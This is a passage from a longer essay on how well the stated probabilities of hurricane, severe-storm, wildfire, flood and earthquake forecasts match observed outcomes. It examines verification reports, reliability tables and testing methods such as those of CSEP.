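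The probabilities in the Atlantic 7-day forecasts add up to 300, but storms followed about 385 of the forecasts. Cangialosi and Martinez call this a slight low bias, but storms followed 62% of the 40% forecasts and were more frequent than forecast at every stated probability from 10% to 90%. If the forecasts were independent, the difference between 300 and 385 would be about seven standard errors. But each storm accounts for about 21 of the 385, and counting those as a single case reduces the difference to 1.5 standard errors. The same calculation for the eastern Pacific gives 1.4. Combining the two basins gives about two standard errors, which is borderline evidence that the 7-day probabilities were too low. Resampling whole disturbances, as in a block bootstrap, would give a better estimate of the uncertainty, but it requires data for each disturbance.

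### Comparing seasons

The National Hurricane Center's report on 2022 has similar tables, but for a 5-day period instead of a 7-day one. The table compares the forecast-to-observed ratios for the two years. A ratio below 1 means the forecasts were too low.

| Season and basin | 2-day ratio | Longer-range ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 Atlantic | 1.39 | 1.09 (5-day) |
| 2022 eastern Pacific | 0.84 | 0.77 (5-day) |
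| 2024 Atlantic | 0.94 | 0.78 (7-day) |
| 2024 eastern Pacific | 0.95 | 0.77 (7-day) |

In the Atlantic in 2022, the 2-day forecasts were much too high. For example, storms formed after only 43% of the forecasts that gave a 70% chance. The centre attributes most of this to storms forming later than expected. The 5-day ratio supports that explanation, because a storm that forms a day or two late still counts as a success for a 5-day forecast. Chance may also have contributed, as the difference is only about 1.7 standard errors if each storm's eight outlooks count as one case.

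*Successes & Challenges in Tropical Cyclone Genesis Forecasting in 2023* (Papin, 2024) reports a slight low bias in the Atlantic forecasts for 2023, after a high bias in 2022. The combined forecasts for 2021 to 2023 were close to the diagonal. Papin, a forecaster at the centre, attributes this to the larger sample. That is partly right, but pooling a high year with a low one can also hide the error in each.

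The 2-day forecasts are too high in some years and too low in others, and Cangialosi and colleagues find the combined Atlantic record for 2023 to 2025 well calibrated. The 7-day forecasts have been too low since they began, in the Atlantic in 2023 and in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific in 2024 and 2025. The eastern Pacific's 5-day forecasts were also too low in 2022. This consistency is stronger evidence of a real bias than any single season would be.

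A preview of the 2025 results was more favourable. In *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025) called both the 2-day and 7-day Atlantic probabilities well calibrated, though they noted that the low 7-day ones were sometimes too low. Such a bias matters to someone with a cost-loss ratio of 0.40, who acts only when the forecast probability is above 40%. In the eastern Pacific in 2024, this person would have done nothing at a 7-day forecast of 30%, although storms followed 46% of those forecasts.

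### What the formation probabilities leave out

Forecasters state probabilities in steps of 10 points, so a forecast of 0% may stand for any probability below about 5%. This rounding fits the 2-day results for 2024, when storms followed about 3% of the 0% forecasts across both basins. It can't explain the 5-day results for the eastern Pacific in 2022, when storms followed 15% of the 116 forecasts of 0%. Users with low cost-loss ratios need finer steps near 0%.

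The tables also leave out disturbances that forecasters had not yet listed. The centre issues 28 outlooks in seven days, but the average Atlantic storm in 2024 appeared in only about 21 of them before it formed. Counting the other seven as forecasts of zero would have lowered the 7-day ratio from 0.78 to about 0.60. A blank area on the map is therefore less reassuring than the reliability table suggests. Papin notes that in 2023 forecasters identified the disturbance that became Hurricane Idalia only about two and a half days before the storm formed.

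The probabilities don't indicate where a storm will form or whom it will hit. The 7-day outlook includes a predicted formation area for each disturbance, and in 2025 those areas contained the place of formation 81% of the time in the Atlantic and 95% in the eastern Pacific. For Tropical Storm Jose in 2023, only about 40% of the outlooks had the right place, and none of those with a probability above 60% did. Those forecasts still count as successes in a reliability diagram because Jose formed.

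### The forecast cone and the new AI models

Once a storm exists, the forecasting centre publishes a cone showing where the middle of the storm will probably go. The cone joins a series of circles, one for each forecast time. Staff size each circle so that it would have contained two-thirds of the official forecast errors from the previous five years. This resembles recalibrating intervals, but every storm in a basin gets the same circles, so the cone does not widen when a particular storm is hard to predict.

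The cone also lags behind improvements in forecasting. Average Atlantic track errors in 2024 were 20% to 39% smaller than in the previous five years, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. The circles for 2024 were based on those larger errors, so they probably contained more than two-thirds of the storm positions.

The centre first used AI models in its real-time work in 2025. One was Google DeepMind's ensemble, and Cangialosi and colleagues checked the average of its members as a single forecast. In the Atlantic, its average track error two days ahead was 41 nautical miles, compared with 49 for the official forecast. In the eastern Pacific, its error five days ahead was 87 nautical miles, compared with 112 for the official forecast. Its forecasts of storm strength were also competitive.

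These results cover only track and intensity errors. The 2025 report doesn't check any probabilities from AI models, for either storm formation or track. Averaging an ensemble into one track discards the spread that would show its uncertainty, so a small average error in that track doesn't show whether the spread was right. Some AI ensembles forecast record heat well but record wind poorly, which is a reason to check each kind of probability separately. The report also doesn't show whether the new models changed the calibration of the formation outlooks, which forecasters still set themselves.

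### Tornado, hail and wind probabilities

The Storm Prediction Center, part of the US National Weather Service, forecasts severe thunderstorms. It or its predecessors have issued a daily outlook since 1955, originally based on forecasters' subjective expectations (Storm Prediction Center, 2021). The outlooks now also give probabilities. *Day One Storm Prediction Center Convective Outlook Verification Between 2011–2016* (Flynt, 2019) defines the probability in the one-day outlook as the chance of a tornado, hail at least 1 inch across or wind of at least 50 knots within 25 miles of a point.

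A circle with a radius of 25 miles covers nearly 2,000 square miles, so this probability is far higher than the chance of damage to a particular house. Suppose the tornado probability is 10%, and any tornado would leave a track 5 miles long and 200 yards wide. The track would cover about 0.6 square miles, so the overall chance of a tornado hitting a given house in the circle is about 1 in 35,000. A town's emergency manager can use the 10% to decide on staffing, but a homeowner can't compare it directly with their own cost-loss ratio.

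The large circle also makes neighbouring cases strongly dependent. On a grid with points 5 miles apart, one tornado report counts as an event at about 80 points.

In *Probabilistic Verification of Storm Prediction Center Convective Outlooks*, Herman, Nielsen and Schumacher turned eight years of one-day outlooks, and four and a half years of outlooks for the following two days, into grids of probabilities, which they checked with reliability diagrams and the Brier skill score. A conference summary of the work, *Thorough Probabilistic Verification of Storm Prediction Center Forecasts* (2018), reports little trend in skill over those years. The record is now old, and a stable skill score does not by itself establish calibration.

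The centre draws lines on these maps at set probabilities, and the researchers made one set of grids by interpolating between the lines. This choice can change the reliability results. Suppose a town lies halfway between the 15% and 30% lines, and severe hail occurs near such towns 20% of the time. The forecast counts as 15% without interpolation, which looks too low, and as 22.5% with it, which looks too high.

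### The effect of incomplete storm reports

Data on the outcomes of these forecasts come mostly from people on the ground. *Using Machine Learning to Calibrate Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance of Severe Weather Hazards* (2020) describes their reports as error-prone but the best data available for individual hazards.

Missing reports make forecast probabilities look too high, especially when storms are isolated. A single report within 25 miles is enough for the outlook to count as a success. Suppose observers report half of all severe hailstorms, independently of one another. The chance that the record shows an event is then 50% if one such storm passes within 25 miles, and 88% if three do. A calibrated forecaster would therefore seem to overstate the risk by a factor of two when storms are isolated, but by only 14% in an outbreak. Forecast probabilities are usually low for isolated storms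 and high for outbreaks, so missing reports would make the reliability curve steeper, as underconfidence does.

Incomplete hail reports can also hide errors in the forecasts. Forecasters and models both learn from these reports, so their probabilities may come to match the chance that hail is reported. In a thinly populated county, the forecasts would then look calibrated when checked against the same reports, but would understate how often hail falls. Checking them against an independent record, such as one from radar, could reveal the problem.

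### Machine-learned guidance

Colorado State University's machine-learning system forecasts severe weather with random forests. *A new paradigm for medium-range severe weather forecasts* (2022) describes a version that forecasts four to eight days ahead. Its developers trained it on nine years of retrospective forecasts from a US weather ensemble, paired with historical records of severe weather.

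The system's probabilities above 15% tended to be too low, whereas the Storm Prediction Center's outlooks were calibrated up to seven days ahead. Averaging many trees may have contributed to the error, because it pulls forecasts away from the extremes. Recalibration or a forecaster who knows about this kind of error could correct it.

The human forecasters' better calibration doesn't necessarily make their outlooks more useful. According to the same study, they often keep outlooks for these days small and infrequent, partly because of how the public might react. Forecasters who highlight an area only when they are confident can be well calibrated for those areas but give no warning of many other storms. They can use the model to find areas they would otherwise leave blank.

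US researchers are developing the Warn-on-Forecast System, an ensemble that simulates individual thunderstorms over the next few hours. The ensemble doesn't directly predict reports of hail or tornadoes, so researchers in the 2020 study trained three kinds of machine-learning model to convert its output into probabilities, up to two and a half hours ahead. The models used forecasts from spring experiments in 2017 to 2019. All three did better than a baseline that counted ensemble members with strong rotation in a storm's updraft, even though the researchers had tuned the baseline for each hazard. The researchers did not compare the models with existing severe weather prediction systems.

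*Developing Machine Learning-Based Watch-to-Warning Severe Weather Guidance from the Warn-on-Forecast System* (2026) compares two newer models with a similar baseline. The newer models' advantage was clearest at probability thresholds of 40% to 60%. They rarely placed the areas at risk far from where the ensemble did, which suggests that they mainly changed the size of the probabilities. Better warnings at a 50% threshold don't show that events given a 50% chance happen half the time.

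The table shows who or what sets each of these probabilities.

| Forecast | Who or what sets the probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane centre's formation outlooks | Forecasters, with models as guidance | In operation |
| Hurricane forecast cone | A fixed rule based on past errors, applied to the forecasters' track | In operation |
| Storm Prediction Center outlooks | Forecasters, with models as guidance | In operation |
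| Colorado State system | Random forests | Guidance for forecasters |
| Warn-on-Forecast machine-learning models | Models applied to an ensemble | Research, intended as guidance |

### What feedback contributes

Forecasters who set probabilities by judgement need to find out how often their 30% forecasts come true. Severe-storm forecasters can learn the outcome within a day. Melick, Jirak and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which participants made probability forecasts of severe thunderstorms and checked them the next day against preliminary storm reports. Hurricane forecasters also see outcomes within days, but a season of 18 Atlantic storms gives them few separate cases to learn from.

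Publishing the results also lets users correct a bias even if the forecasters don't. The hurricane centre's *Forecast Verification* page links to annual reports going back to 1968, though the methods have changed. The centre printed the numbers of forecasts for 2022 and 2024, which made it possible to test its descriptions above. The 2025 report has diagrams but not these numbers, which makes such a test much harder.

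It is hard to tell from these records how much feedback improves calibration. The switch from high forecasts in 2022 to low ones in 2023 may have been overcorrection, but with so few storms it could also be chance. In April 2025, before that year's outlooks began, the centre reported that its 7-day forecasts were biased low, and the bias appeared again. Forecasters may have judged the earlier evidence too weak to act on.

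None of these verification reports isolates the effect of feedback, because while forecasters were receiving it, their models also improved and the longer outlook grew from five days to seven. A cleaner test would be to give reliability tables to a randomly chosen half of a group of forecasters and compare the calibration of both halves over the following months. Thunderstorm forecasts would suit this test better than forecasts of hurricane formation, because thunderstorms provide many more separate events in a season.

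## How fire, flood and earthquake probabilities have held up in use

The hurricane centre's tables let anyone compare a stated probability with what happened. Evaluations of fire and flood forecasts often measure other qualities, such as how well a map ranks places by risk or how closely a single forecast follows a river's flow. The most direct evidence on calibration comes from a US map of annual burn probabilities. In western mountain forests, the map understated the risk most in the places it rated safest. Earthquake scientists test their forecasts under stricter rules, but they have few earthquakes to test them against.

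### ECMWF's Probability of Fire

ECMWF has run its Probability of Fire model in real time since 2023. *From fire danger to fire activity forecast* (Di Giuseppe) describes a daily global forecast for the next 10 days, on grids of 9 km and 1 km. The model consists of boosted decision trees, and its inputs include weather, vegetation, lightning, population and roads.

The developers trained the model on fires that satellites detected, so it forecasts the chance that a satellite will detect a fire. ECMWF's *PoF in a Box*, a set of public notebooks for building local versions, notes that the model can therefore perform no better than the satellites. If the satellites miss a third of fires, a calibrated 5% forecast of a detection means a 7.5% chance of a fire.

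ECMWF's claims for the model are mostly about accuracy and skill. In *A Global Probability-of-Fire (PoF) Forecast*, McNorton, Di Giuseppe and colleagues (2024) report that the model outperforms existing fire indices and gives accurate forecasts up to 10 days ahead, and in some cases up to 30. A paper in Nature Communications in April 2025 evaluated the model's performance in 2023 and in recent extreme fires. ECMWF's *Scientists present new ML tool for improved fire prediction* announced the paper's main result, that using all the data sources improved predictive skill by up to 30%.

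These claims also use the word "reliability", but with a different meaning. *Data matters most* (Di Giuseppe, McNorton and Wetterhall, 2026) reports large improvements in forecast reliability, described as fewer false alarms without a loss of sensitivity to dangerous conditions. A model can achieve that and still forecast a 10% probability where fires follow 5% of the time. Neither the paper's summary nor the 2025 announcement compares forecast probabilities with observed frequencies.

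Outperforming the Fire Weather Index is also weak evidence that a model is calibrated. The index doesn't give a probability, so a direct comparison can test only ranking or detection. Despite its name, ECMWF's older Fire Occurrence Probability Index doesn't give the probability of a fire either. Di Giuseppe describes it as running from 0 to 1, where 1 means high flammability rather than certain fire.

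*Global Data-Driven Prediction of Fire Activity* (McNorton, 2025) evaluates a fire prediction system's first year of operation using major fires, including those in Canada in 2023 and Los Angeles in 2025. These cases can show whether the model would have helped before a disaster, but they can't test its calibration because they were chosen by their outcome.

Forecasts on the two grids can be checked against each other without fire records. A 9 km cell contains 81 cells of 1 km, so its probability of a detection can't be lower than the highest of the 81 probabilities or higher than their sum. Forecasts that break this rule can't all be calibrated for the same kind of event.

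### Maps of annual burn probability

A burn-probability map gives the chance that each place will burn in a given year. The US Forest Service makes its national map with FSim, a program that simulates fires over thousands of years with different weather and ignition points. If a cell burns in 50 of 10,000 simulated years, its burn probability is 0.5%. As with an ensemble, this fraction matches the real probability only if the simulated years resemble real ones.

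Carlson's *Evaluating a simulation-based wildfire burn probability map for the conterminous US* compares the version released in 2020 with 3,112 fires from 2016 to 2022. The map is based on vegetation data from 2014 and fires up to 2015, so it used none of the test fires. Carlson divided the country into 128 regions with similar fire patterns, and split the burnable land in each into five equal areas, from the lowest burn probability to the highest. Adding up the probabilities in each area gives the share of burning that the map predicted there.

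On average, the fifth of the land rated riskiest on the map contained 38% of the burned area, compared with a predicted 53%. (The paper's text gives 40%, but its table gives 38%.) If the ratings were unrelated to where fires burned, that share would be about 20%. The map therefore separates riskier land from safer land but overstates the difference.

The largest errors were in the north-western forested mountains, where the map predicted that 0.57% of the land would burn each year and about 1.2% did. Combining these figures with the shares for each fifth gives only an approximate reliability table, because Carlson's shares weight every region equally, whatever its size.

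| Land, by mapped probability | Mapped annual probability | Share that burned per year | Forecast-to-observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.09% | 0.60% | 0.14 |
| Second fifth | 0.26% | 0.96% | 0.27 |
| Middle fifth | 0.43% | 1.26% | 0.34 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.68% | 1.44% | 0.48 |
| Highest fifth | 1.43% | 1.68% | 0.85 |

The map's probabilities were too low everywhere, by a factor of about seven on the land it rated safest but only 1.2 on the land it rated most dangerous. Suppose a homeowner in the lowest fifth can pay $300 a year for measures that would prevent a $100,000 loss. Their cost-loss ratio is 0.3%, so the measures would not be worth buying at the map's probability of 0.09%, but would be at the observed rate of 0.60%.

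Much of the error came from a few very large fires. Across the West, about three-quarters of the area burned by ordinary fires was in the two highest-rated classes, compared with less than half of the area burned by the largest 1% of fires. These largest fires often reached high-elevation forests that had rarely burned in the years used to tune the simulations.

### How much seven years can show

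Some researchers doubt that a short record can test a fire probability map. After a study compared Canadian maps with 138 fires in Alberta, Parisien and colleagues objected that a few years of real fires can't represent the range of outcomes in thousands of simulated years. Carlson accepts this for individual cells but argues that researchers can still check, over large regions, whether fires burn where the map gives them a higher probability.

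The objection justifies wide margins of error. The study included 1,858 fires in the West, but the largest 26 made up 27% of the burned area, and the largest 135 made up 60%. With sizes this unequal, the fires provide no more information about the total burned area than about 260 equal fires would. Even that figure assumes the fires were independent, which is doubtful because 11 of the largest 26 burned in the summer and autumn of 2020.

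Differences between years matter even more. Fires burned an average of 23,416 square kilometres a year nationwide from 2016 to 2022, compared with 14,235 in the years used to tune the map. If the years are independent, this increase is about two standard errors. Chance could explain part of it, but Carlson expects extreme fire years to become more common as the climate warms. If they do, the probabilities in a map tuned to older weather would remain too low.

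A newer version of the map, with vegetation from 2020 and more recent weather, did better. In 2021 and 2022, 48% of the burned area in the West was in its highest-rated fifth, compared with 29% for the older version. Two years are too few for a firm conclusion, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the newer weather and vegetation data.

### When a burn-probability test measures only ranking

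In *Benchmarking performance of annual burn probability modeling against subsequent wildfire activity*, Moran, Thompson and colleagues (2025) tested annually updated FSim maps in California from 2020 to 2023. Between 57% and 80% of the burned area was in the highest-rated fifth of the state. The average burn probability was 3.4 to 4.5 times as high on burned land as on unburned land. They conclude that the maps performed reliably.

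These results show strong discrimination, but halving every probability on the maps would leave both unchanged, so they don't show whether the probabilities are too high or too low overall. Finding 80% of the burned area in the top fifth supports the predicted contrast between places only if the map's probabilities implied a share of about 80% there.

Moran and colleagues also report average logarithmic skill scores of 0.28 to 0.34 against two reference models. These scores depend on calibration, because the logarithmic score is proper, and they support the claim that the maps were better than the reference models. They don't show whether the probabilities were too high or too low.

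Other users of such maps have made similar checks. One, in *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending*, also shows how a scale can be mistaken for a probability.

This 2026 paper plans sensor sites and drone routes with a fixed map of California from the company Pyrologix. In each year it reports from 2021 to 2024, between 74% and 78% of fires started in cells above the map's median value of 0.619. If the map's values were annual probabilities, half the state would have at least a 62% chance of burning every year, so the scale must be a relative rating.

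CarbonPlan's *Basic burn probability benchmarking* compares a national map with more than 70 years of fire perimeters and finds higher average probabilities on land that burned. The same perimeters could also be used to test calibration. Land with a constant 1% annual probability has about a 50% chance of burning at least once in 70 years (1 − 0.99^70 = 0.505), so about half of it should lie inside a past fire perimeter. The test would need complete records of fires that the map's makers had not used to tune the simulations.

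### Testing daily fire models on the whole map

In *Operational evaluation of data-driven forest fire forecasting models*, Alvi, Costa Saura and Epicoco (2026) argue that evaluators should test daily forecasts by running a model over the entire map every day, not just on a selected sample. They tested four research networks this way for Greece and the surrounding region, over 149 summer days in 2020 and 2021. On the 103 days with fires, they measured daily recall, the share of that day's fire cells to which a network gave a probability above 0.5. On the 46 days without fires, they counted the cells with high probabilities.

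The networks ranked differently on the two kinds of test. ConvLSTM, which uses ten days of conditions instead of one, had the lowest precision and recall on the selected sample. But on the full map, its median daily recall was 0.92, compared with 0.82 to 0.84 for the others, and it gave fewer high probabilities on days without fires. This is good evidence that a selected sample can mislead someone choosing a model.

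Alvi and colleagues did not measure calibration, so their result isn't evidence of it. Their training sample had two non-fires for every fire, but fires were much rarer on the full map, which had about 1.2 million cells and only about 25,600 usable fire cases in 13 years. A rough correction for this difference in fire frequency turns an output of 0.5 into a probability of about 1 in 100,000. The true value could be quite different, because the researchers took non-fires only from fire seasons, land that can burn, and days without a fire anywhere in the region.

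Another problem is that the false-alarm test covers only days without fires, and daily recall does not count false alarms. A network that flagged the entire map on every fire day would get perfect recall without being penalized for false alarms. Reporting the share of the map flagged on all 149 days would fix this.

A day without fires doesn't show that its forecast probabilities were wrong either. Suppose fires start independently at the same average rate every day. If 46 of 149 days have none, that rate is about 1.2 fires a day. A forecaster who knew the rate would expect about 1.2 fires every day, including those 46. Judging forecasts only on days without fires rewards low probabilities, just as judging them only after disasters rewards high ones.

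Alvi and colleagues also averaged seven ConvLSTM networks. The average gave fewer high probabilities on days without fires than the worst of the seven did, but did not improve recall. On 27 August 2021, all seven networks missed every fire cell.

### Flood probabilities from an ensemble

The Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), part of the European Union's Copernicus emergency service, forecasts rivers worldwide up to 30 days ahead. It issues exceedance probabilities, the chance that a river's flow will pass a threshold such as the 20-year flood (a flow the river reaches once in 20 years on average). ECMWF's *Hydrological Products* explains that each probability is the share of ensemble members above the threshold. A summary map shows the probabilities as colours. In one version of ECMWF's scheme, light purple means a 30% to 50% chance of a 20-year flood, and dark purple means more than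 75%.

The threshold can make these probabilities wrong even if the ensemble's spread is right. GloFAS calculates its thresholds from a reanalysis, a simulation of past river flow. If the forecast flows drift upwards at longer lead times, they will exceed a fixed threshold too often.

Suppose a river's highest flow each year follows a Gumbel distribution, the standard curve that GloFAS uses, with a location of 1,000 cubic metres per second and a scale of 200. Its 20-year flood, the flow exceeded in 5% of years, is about 1,594 cubic metres per second. If long-range forecasts are 20% too high, they exceed that level whenever the real flow is above 1,328. The forecasts then show a "20-year flood" in 17.6% of years, or about once every six years.

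Zsoter, Prudhomme and colleagues tested a remedy in *Using ensemble reforecasts to generate flood thresholds for improved global flood forecasting*. They calculated a separate threshold for each lead time from the forecasts themselves. In the example, the threshold for long-range forecasts would rise by 20%, and those forecasts would again exceed it in 5% of years. They reran GloFAS on past dates from 1997 to 2016 and compared the thresholds for 5,665 river basins using Brier scores and reliability diagrams.

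| Lead time | Gap between the two kinds of threshold | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| First few days | Under 5% on day 1 | Reanalysis thresholds are adequate |
| Later | Over 50% in large parts of the world by day 30 | Thresholds that vary with lead time give more reliable and skilful forecasts |

The forecast-based thresholds were higher in most of the world. There, fixed thresholds would make long-range flood probabilities too high.

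The study does check calibration, but against floods in a reanalysis rather than river gauge records. The same river model produced both the forecasts and the reanalysis. If that model puts too little water in a river, the probabilities can match the simulated floods and still be wrong about the real ones. The study also fitted its thresholds to the same 20 years it used to judge them, so the benefit could be smaller in other years.

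A river basin has, on average, one 20-year flood in 20 years of records, which is too few to check the forecast probabilities for that basin. Pooling thousands of basins provides enough floods for a reliability diagram, but the floods aren't all independent, because one wet season can flood many rivers together. The pooled result also can't show whether the probabilities are right for a particular river.

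### Google's river and flash-flood forecasts

Google's river model, which supplies the public Flood Hub website, calculates a probability distribution for the flow on each of the next seven days. According to Google Research's *Our Models*, the single forecast for each day is the median of this distribution. The probability that the flow exceeds a flood threshold would be the share of the distribution above that threshold.

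Cohen, Amira and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, tested the current version in 1,223 basins. They evaluated the mean of each distribution with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared differences between the flow and its average)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and always forecasting the river's average flow scores 0. By this measure, the new version extended what the paper calls the reliable horizon by six days in basins with gauges and one day in basins without them, starting from the old version's estimate for the current day. Google Research's *The next chapter in flood resilience* repeats the claim for the public.

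"Reliable" here describes the accuracy of a single value. Suppose two models both forecast a mean flow of 800 cubic metres per second, with a normal distribution and a flood threshold of 1,000. A model with a standard deviation of 100 gives the flood a 2.3% chance, and one with a standard deviation of 200 gives it a 16% chance. Their efficiency is identical, so the test can't show which probability is right. A simple first check would be whether the flow is above the model's 95th percentile on 5% of days. Most of those days would have ordinary flows, so floods would need their own reliability diagram.

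A separate model covers flash floods in cities. Google's *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?* describes its output as the probability of a flash flood, based partly on a weather forecast for the next 24 hours. Wittenberg (2026) reported in *Google uses news reports, AI to forecast flash flooding* that the company was issuing these forecasts in 150 countries.

Google Research's *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* evaluates its forecasts as yes-or-no alerts. It measures precision against floods in news reports and recall against an international disaster database. Because newspapers miss some floods, the researchers audited 100 alerts per continent by hand. They found that many apparent false alarms were real floods, so the true precision is higher than the measured one.

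Precision, the share of alerts followed by floods, could help check calibration if Google also published the average probability behind the alerts. If that average were 60% and floods followed 60% of the alerts, the forecasts above the alert threshold would be right on average. Recall can't be used this way because it measures the share of floods that were preceded by alerts, and calibration depends on how often floods follow a given forecast.

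### Aftershock probabilities

After a large earthquake in the United States, the US Geological Survey (USGS) publishes the chance of at least one aftershock above each of several magnitudes over the next day, week, month and year. It also gives a range for the number of aftershocks. The calculation relies on aftershocks becoming less frequent with time and earthquakes becoming about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude.

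If the expected number of aftershocks is N, a simple formula for the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−N). If a forecaster expects three aftershocks of magnitude 4 or more in the next week, the tenfold rule gives expected numbers of 0.3 for magnitude 5 or more and 0.03 for magnitude 6 or more. The chances of at least one are then 26% and 3%.

A single sequence may have enough small aftershocks to check the first number, but it provides almost no test of the 3%. That probability depends on the tenfold rule, much as the chance of a record in a corrected temperature forecast depends on the assumed shape of the distribution.

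### Earthquake forecasts fixed in advance

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international network of researchers, runs prospective tests of earthquake forecasts. Modellers submit their forecasts or programs before the test period begins, because there are so few large earthquakes that a modeller who already knew where they had happened could adjust a model to fit nearly all of them. The organisers also decide in advance which region, magnitudes, earthquake catalogue and statistical tests to use, so that nobody can later choose the test that makes a model look best.

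The number test compares the forecast number of earthquakes with the observed number, as the forecast-to-observed ratio does, but also allows for chance variation. The basic version assumes that earthquakes are independent and calculates the probability of a count at least as far from the forecast as the observed one. If 20 earthquakes are forecast and 31 happen, the probability of 31 or more under the forecast is about 1.3%, so the forecast fails a two-sided test at the 5% level.

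Aftershocks make the basic test too strict. If clustering doubles the variance of the count, 31 earthquakes are about 1.7 standard errors above the forecast of 20, and the forecast passes. A fair test needs a forecast of how much the count varies as well as its average.

The spatial test ignores the total and checks where the earthquakes happened:

1. Divide the expected number in each map cell by the expected total, to get the cell's share.
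2. Add up the logarithms of the shares for the cells where earthquakes happened. A low total means that many were in places the forecast considered unlikely.
3. Simulate thousands of sets with the same number of earthquakes, placed at random according to the forecast's own shares, and calculate the total for each.
4. Reject the forecast if the real total is lower than 95% of the simulated ones.

Suppose a forecast puts 80% of earthquakes in zone A and 20% in zone B, but five out of ten happen in zone B. If the forecast were right, five or more would happen there only 3.3% of the time, so the forecast fails the test.

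A map can pass the spatial test without any information about where earthquakes are likely. If it gives every cell the same share, it gets the same total wherever the earthquakes strike, as long as no two are in the same cell. Like Ada's constant forecast, such a map avoids false distinctions by making none. Testers therefore also compare forecasts with each other, using the logarithmic score.

In an early prospective experiment, several groups submitted forecasts for California covering the five years from 2006, during which 31 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more occurred. The most successful forecast, by Agnès Helmstetter and colleagues, was a map made by smoothing the locations of past small earthquakes. The result supports using this method to rank places by how likely earthquakes are, but even if the 31 earthquakes had been independent, the margin of error on the overall rate would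 have been about 35%. The actual margin was wider because several were aftershocks of a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in Mexico in 2010.

Those forecasts gave long-term rates, so their results don't show whether a 26% chance of an aftershock next week is right. Evaluators can check the USGS forecasts by comparing the forecast ranges with the actual aftershock counts over many sequences. Weekly updates for one sequence aren't independent tests, because an unusually active sequence can exceed its forecast range several weeks in a row.

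### What each field's tests can detect

| Forecast | Status | What the evaluation measured | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF Probability of Fire | In operation | Skill, false alarms and performance in major fires | First year of operation and selected major fires |
| US burn-probability map | In public use | Expected and observed burned area | 7 years, with 27% of the western area from 26 fires |
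| Californian burn-probability maps | In public use | Ranking and logarithmic score | 4 years |
| Greek fire networks | Research | Detection, and false alarms on days without fires | 103 days with fires and 46 without |
| GloFAS | In operation, tested on past dates | Calibration against simulated rivers | 20 years, or about one 20-year flood per basin |
| Google river model | In operation | Accuracy of the mean flow | 1,223 basins |
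| Google flash-flood model | In operation | Precision and recall of alerts | News reports, a disaster database and an audit of 100 alerts per continent |
| Californian earthquake forecasts | Research | Number and location | 31 earthquakes |

Fire and flood researchers could adopt the earthquake rules with little effort. An agency could archive each day's probabilities before the outcomes are known, name the satellite or gauge record that will be used to check them, and publish the expected and observed totals each year. Daily fire forecasts would allow a useful number test much sooner than earthquake forecasts, because fires are far more common.

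Earthquake researchers, in turn, could use the method of the burn-probability study, which compared expected and observed totals at each level of mapped risk. Errors in different places can cancel out in the number test, and the spatial test combines them into a single result. A table by risk level would show users which probabilities to distrust, although 31 earthquakes are enough for only two or three rows.
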